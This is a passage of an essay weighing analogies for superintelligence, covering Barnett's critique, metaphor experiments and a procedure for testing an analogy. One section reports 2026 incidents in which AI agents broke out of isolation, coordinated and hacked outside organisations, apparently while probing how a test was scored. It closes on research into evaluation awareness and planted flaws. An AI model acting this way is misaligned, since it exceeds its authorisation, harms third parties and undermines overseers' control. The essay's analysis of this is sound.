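| The mitochondrion's ancestor and its host | Not after the merger | Control of most of the genes | Only by evolving together | Survival |
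| Members and their company or state | In part | Pooled work, money and legal rights | Yes, by writing its rules | Votes, courts and the chance to leave |

### Fifty years on

For each row, we can ask whether humans would still make any important decisions fifty years after the first superintelligence, such as how most land and energy is used or whether a particular AI system keeps running.

The analogies to gorillas, ants, pets, livestock, protected wildlife and visiting aliens cannot support a forecast. They all begin after the stronger party has taken control. In Conitzer's version, the ants have willing helpers but still decide only what an ant can understand, because he assumes that the gap in understanding never closes.

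The analogy with foragers who met farming has two possible outcomes, depending on who the farmers are. If people take up the new way of life themselves, their descendants decide everything. This assumes that the descendants are human. If machines are the farmers, people become marginal. This assumes that people and machines need the same land. A forecast for fifty years also needs an assumption about speed. A farming population that doubles every 900 years grows by only about 4 per cent in fifty years, so prehistory gives no reason to expect the change that soon. The short timescale comes from Hanson's extrapolation.

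In the conquest analogy, the answer is no for Mexico and yes for Siam. For humanity, it depends on whether people could get hold of the newcomers' technology and exploit divisions among them.

Writers often use the horse analogy to describe a bleak future, but it assumes that humans stay in control, because a human farmer replaces the horse with a tractor that has no aims.

Pensioners, landowners and the citizens of oil states can keep some influence for fifty years if somebody enforces their claims, and British landowners kept theirs for longer. But calendar years may be the wrong unit for a world with much faster minds. If machines thought a thousand times faster than people, as Hanson supposes of his simulated brains, fifty years for people would be 50,000 for the machines, about ten times as long as people have had writing.

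In the family comparisons, how humans fare depends on what the maker passed on and whether anyone can enforce it. The baby decides very little but gets what it needs, because Hinton assumes a mother who cares. In the natural selection comparison, the maker gets nothing because it could not check its work. Ageing parents keep what they were promised as long as the court is stronger than the heir. The question of who decides hardly makes sense for the mitochondrion, since a merger leaves no separate party. Members of a company or state keep a say as long as it needs them or they can leave.

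Most of these answers depend on whether the other side has aims of its own, and on whether anything still makes it take people's wishes into account. Writers have usually decided both points before choosing a source, so counting the rows can't produce a probability. Animals fill six rows because people treat animals in many ways, and a separate row for cats would add another "no" but no evidence.

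### Pictures that pass for models

In 2024 Matthew Barnett, a researcher who later co-founded Mechanize, argued against most analogies for AI risk. His main complaint is that an analogy leads listeners to think the speaker has a specific, credible model of how AI will behave when the speaker has none. He accepts analogies that explain a concept, but objects when a forecast depends on one.

Barnett also thinks people choose comparisons for the impression they give. For example, Ajeya Cotra relayed a comparison between training AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which might tear someone's face off as an adult however carefully it was raised. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. The chimpanzee shows that a well-raised animal could turn out dangerous, but not that AI is more likely to resemble a chimpanzee than a retriever. He sees no strong reason to prefer either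 comparison.

Barnett finds the same bias in the way people criticise analogies. Cotra rejects comparing AI to Google Maps because programmers decided what Google Maps should do and wrote the code for it, which is not how developers produce AI systems. Barnett agrees, but thinks the comparison to chimpanzees deserves the same scrutiny, because developers select AI systems for good behaviour and researchers don't generally breed chimpanzees for it.

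Barnett's essay describes the future he expects, in which AI systems are "born" into human society, learn its languages and befriend hundreds of millions of people. A commenter on the essay pointed out that this description makes readers think of children, and that a reader who had aliens in mind would find the same facts alarming. The commenter preferred an explicit analogy, because its assumptions are stated and critics can attack it. Barnett replied that he had presented the passage as a picture, not an argument.

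The commenter is right that a hidden comparison is harder to challenge, but an open analogy often leaves unclear which similarity matters. "AI is like a chimpanzee" could refer to the animal's strength, its wild ancestry or its inability to discuss what it wants.

Other commenters questioned Barnett's alternative, which he had called a fairly simple extension of existing trends. Extending a trend also means choosing a comparison, in this case between today's AI systems and later ones, and today's systems may be a poor guide to systems far more able than people. One commenter thought the most natural comparisons need the most caution because they inspire the most confidence. Few people think they know what an alien would do, but it is easy to assume that methods that work on present systems will keep working. Barnett doubted that "alien" is so neutral, since it can bring to mind a film monster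 bent on extermination.

Another commenter objected to ranking sources at all. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields with shaking strings, and it would be silly to complain that a field isn't made of string. The comparison should be judged by whether it supports the point it is meant to make, which is also the standard in Bartha's test.

To estimate a probability, Barnett recommends collecting all the relevant cases and counting the outcomes. This is better than choosing a favourite analogy, but the result depends on which cases count as relevant. People have domesticated only about 0.4 per cent of mammal species, which makes the golden retriever look like a rare exception, but they never tried to breed most of the others. Among mammals that people have bred for tameness over many generations, the success rate is probably far higher, although failed attempts may have left no record.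 A forecast based on these cases therefore first needs an argument about whether AI belongs with the animals people bred or with all the rest.

### Whether comparisons sway judgement

Barnett's complaint matters most if comparisons change what people believe or do. Lawyers and officials argue over them. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas collects 55 ways of describing AI and notes what each one draws policymakers' attention to. He sorts them into five themes: what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for and what side effects it has. Calling AI a product, for instance, suggests regulating it under product safety rules, which may miss dangers that arise during development.

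Maas also describes a copyright dispute in which people suing the makers of image generators called the programs collage tools that store compressed copies of the pictures used to train them. Critics instead compared the programs to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. The first comparison implies that the programs copy other people's work, while the second implies that training them might be legal. Similarly, international lawyers have compared autonomous weapons with ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war, and each comparison has different consequences under the laws of war.

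These examples don't measure how much a comparison changes a decision. The total of 55 also depends on how Maas divides the comparisons. His list includes "agent" and "field of science", which many people would consider plain descriptions. In *Narrative Frames*, Stone (2026) coded 685 metaphors from a database, compared the results with 82 studies, and arrived at 49 types of metaphor for analysing debates about AI policy. He complains that researchers use inconsistent definitions and methods, which makes their findings hard to compare.

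In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 12,933 people in the United States to complete a sentence saying what AI is like and why. They recruited about 1,000 people in each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024. After exclusions, which included 276 answers that appeared to be written by ChatGPT, 11,790 metaphors remained. Software grouped these by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into 20 types. The most common were a tool and a brain, at 10 per cent each, and a search engine, at 9 per cent. Comparisons with a child made up 4 per cent, with an animal 2 per cent and with a god 1 per cent.

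A language model estimated how human-like each metaphor made AI seem by judging whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". By this measure, human-like metaphors became 34 per cent more common over the period. A separate measure of warmth rose by 41 per cent, while one of competence fell by 8 per cent.

The metaphors also helped to predict how much people trusted AI. Age, gender, ethnicity, AI use and survey date explained 12 per cent of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21 per cent. But someone who already trusts AI may be more likely to call it a friend, and Cheng and colleagues say they can't determine cause and effect from their data. They also asked how AI works, not what will happen after a singularity. None of their 20 types is a conqueror, a horse or an aristocrat, so the results provide little evidence of how those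 analogies affect forecasts.

Experiments are better at separating cause from effect, and the best-known ones on this subject are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a report on rising crime in an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city, with the same statistics in both versions. When asked for a solution, 74 per cent of the beast group favoured enforcement, such as more police or prisons, compared with 56 per cent of the virus group. The others favoured social reform. Only 3 per cent of the students picked out the metaphor as an influence on their answer.

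In two later experiments, readers chose which aspect of the problem to investigate. The metaphor affected their choice when it came in the first sentence of the report, but not when it came in the last. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people interpret the information that follows. They tested the effect again in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013) and reported that the metaphor still influenced people's choices.

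Other researchers could not find the effect. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four follow-up experiments and added a neutral version of the report that called crime a problem. The largest experiment had 1,026 participants, enough to detect even a small effect. Participants ranked five policies, and the average number of enforcement policies in their top two was 1.05 for the beast version, 1.09 for the virus version and 1.10 for the neutral version. In the two experiments that asked for people's views beforehand, reading about crime moved them towards enforcement whichever version they read.

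Thibodeau and Boroditsky argued in a 2015 reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, that people no longer interpreted one of the policies as they had in 2011, and they ran new experiments that accounted for this. They also reanalysed another laboratory's data and found an effect once they allowed for people's current attitudes to crime. The reanalysis is weaker evidence than a new experiment, because researchers who already know the results can adjust an analysis in many ways.

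A year later, Christmann and Göhring reported reproducing the main effect in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*. FORRT's *Metaphors We Think With*, an online record of attempts to repeat the 2011 study, lists only this attempt and counts it as a success. The record omits the work of Steen and colleagues, which followed up the 2013 experiments.

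A metaphor can probably sway some readers in some conditions, but the effect is unreliable. The effect was also limited in the original study, where most readers of the virus version still chose enforcement. None of these experiments tested forecasts about AI. Comparisons might influence people more on that subject, but this is a guess based on how much less people know about superintelligence than about crime.

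### Evidence from present AI systems

People can now check some of the assumptions in the table against existing AI systems. Developers train these systems on human records, and people converse with them every day, so neither the ant analogy nor the conqueror analogy fits how relations between people and AI have begun. However, a shared language doesn't guarantee shared aims, since fraudsters usually speak the same language as their victims.

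Developers also test their systems and change them, so a plain "no" in the table's column about aims isn't accurate for AI. People still disagree about how well developers succeed and whether the results would last in a much more capable system.

In 2026 several developers reported that their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had gone beyond what they were authorised to do. In August, OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published reports on an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a security test. METR found that agents that should have been isolated had exchanged messages, and that many joined the attack. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests with faulty settings.

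These reports count against the view that AI is a passive tool, like the tractor in the horse analogy, which goes where the farmer drives it. Ordinary software can also do expensive things that nobody wanted, as Knight Capital's did, but OpenAI's agents went further by coordinating an attack that nobody had asked for.

The reports are much weaker evidence that AI systems resemble conquerors. METR judged that the agents' main purpose was to find out how the test's scoring worked, so the attack grew out of a task that people had set, whereas Cortés had ambitions of his own. A closer match might be an employee who breaks the law to meet a sales target. People could also still step in. OpenAI contained its agents and later paused some training, although by then the attack was over.

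All of this evidence comes from systems that fall short of superintelligence. Applying it to a superintelligence is another argument by analogy, and it needs a reason to expect the same findings to hold for more capable systems. There is a good reason for language, because a more capable system is unlikely to lose the ability to talk to people. There is less reason to expect that people will still be able to step in, because that depends on their noticing a problem in time and being able to manage without the system.

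### A procedure for testing an analogy

A reader who meets a new analogy can test it in four steps:

1. Name the feature of the source that is supposed to produce the outcome.
2. Check that the source has this feature and that the feature had that effect.
3. Look for another source with the same feature and the opposite outcome.
4. Argue directly about whether the target has the feature and what it would do there.

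The important feature of the chimpanzee might be its strength. Strength may make an attack worse, but it doesn't explain why an animal would attack, since horses are also strong and people ride them.

A better candidate for the relevant feature is that a kind upbringing doesn't remove the instincts an animal inherits, which is true of chimpanzees. A couple in Connecticut raised a chimpanzee called Travis in their home from infancy, and in 2009 he attacked and maimed a friend of his owner. Golden retrievers are gentle with people, but they don't share this feature, because breeders changed what they inherit. This suggests that what matters is whether people selected for good behaviour over many generations. AI developers do select for good behaviour, so in this respect the retriever is the closer match.

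Testing the retriever analogy in the same way means looking for animals that people selected carefully but that behaved badly, such as some hens. When breeders choose the individual hens that lay the most eggs, they can end up with bullies, because a hen in a crowded cage may do better by pecking the others. In the 1990s the American geneticist William Muir measured each cage's combined results instead and selected whole cages of hens, and deaths fell steeply within a few generations.

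The argument no longer needs the analogy with animals. It now depends on whether developers' tests measure the behaviour people care about, including behaviour in situations too dangerous or unfamiliar to test. Researchers can study part of this directly. They can compare how a system behaves with and without signs that it is being tested, or deliberately train a flaw into a system and see whether colleagues who don't know about it can find it. A forecast about superintelligence would also need an argument about whether such tests would still work on a system more capable than the tests' designers.
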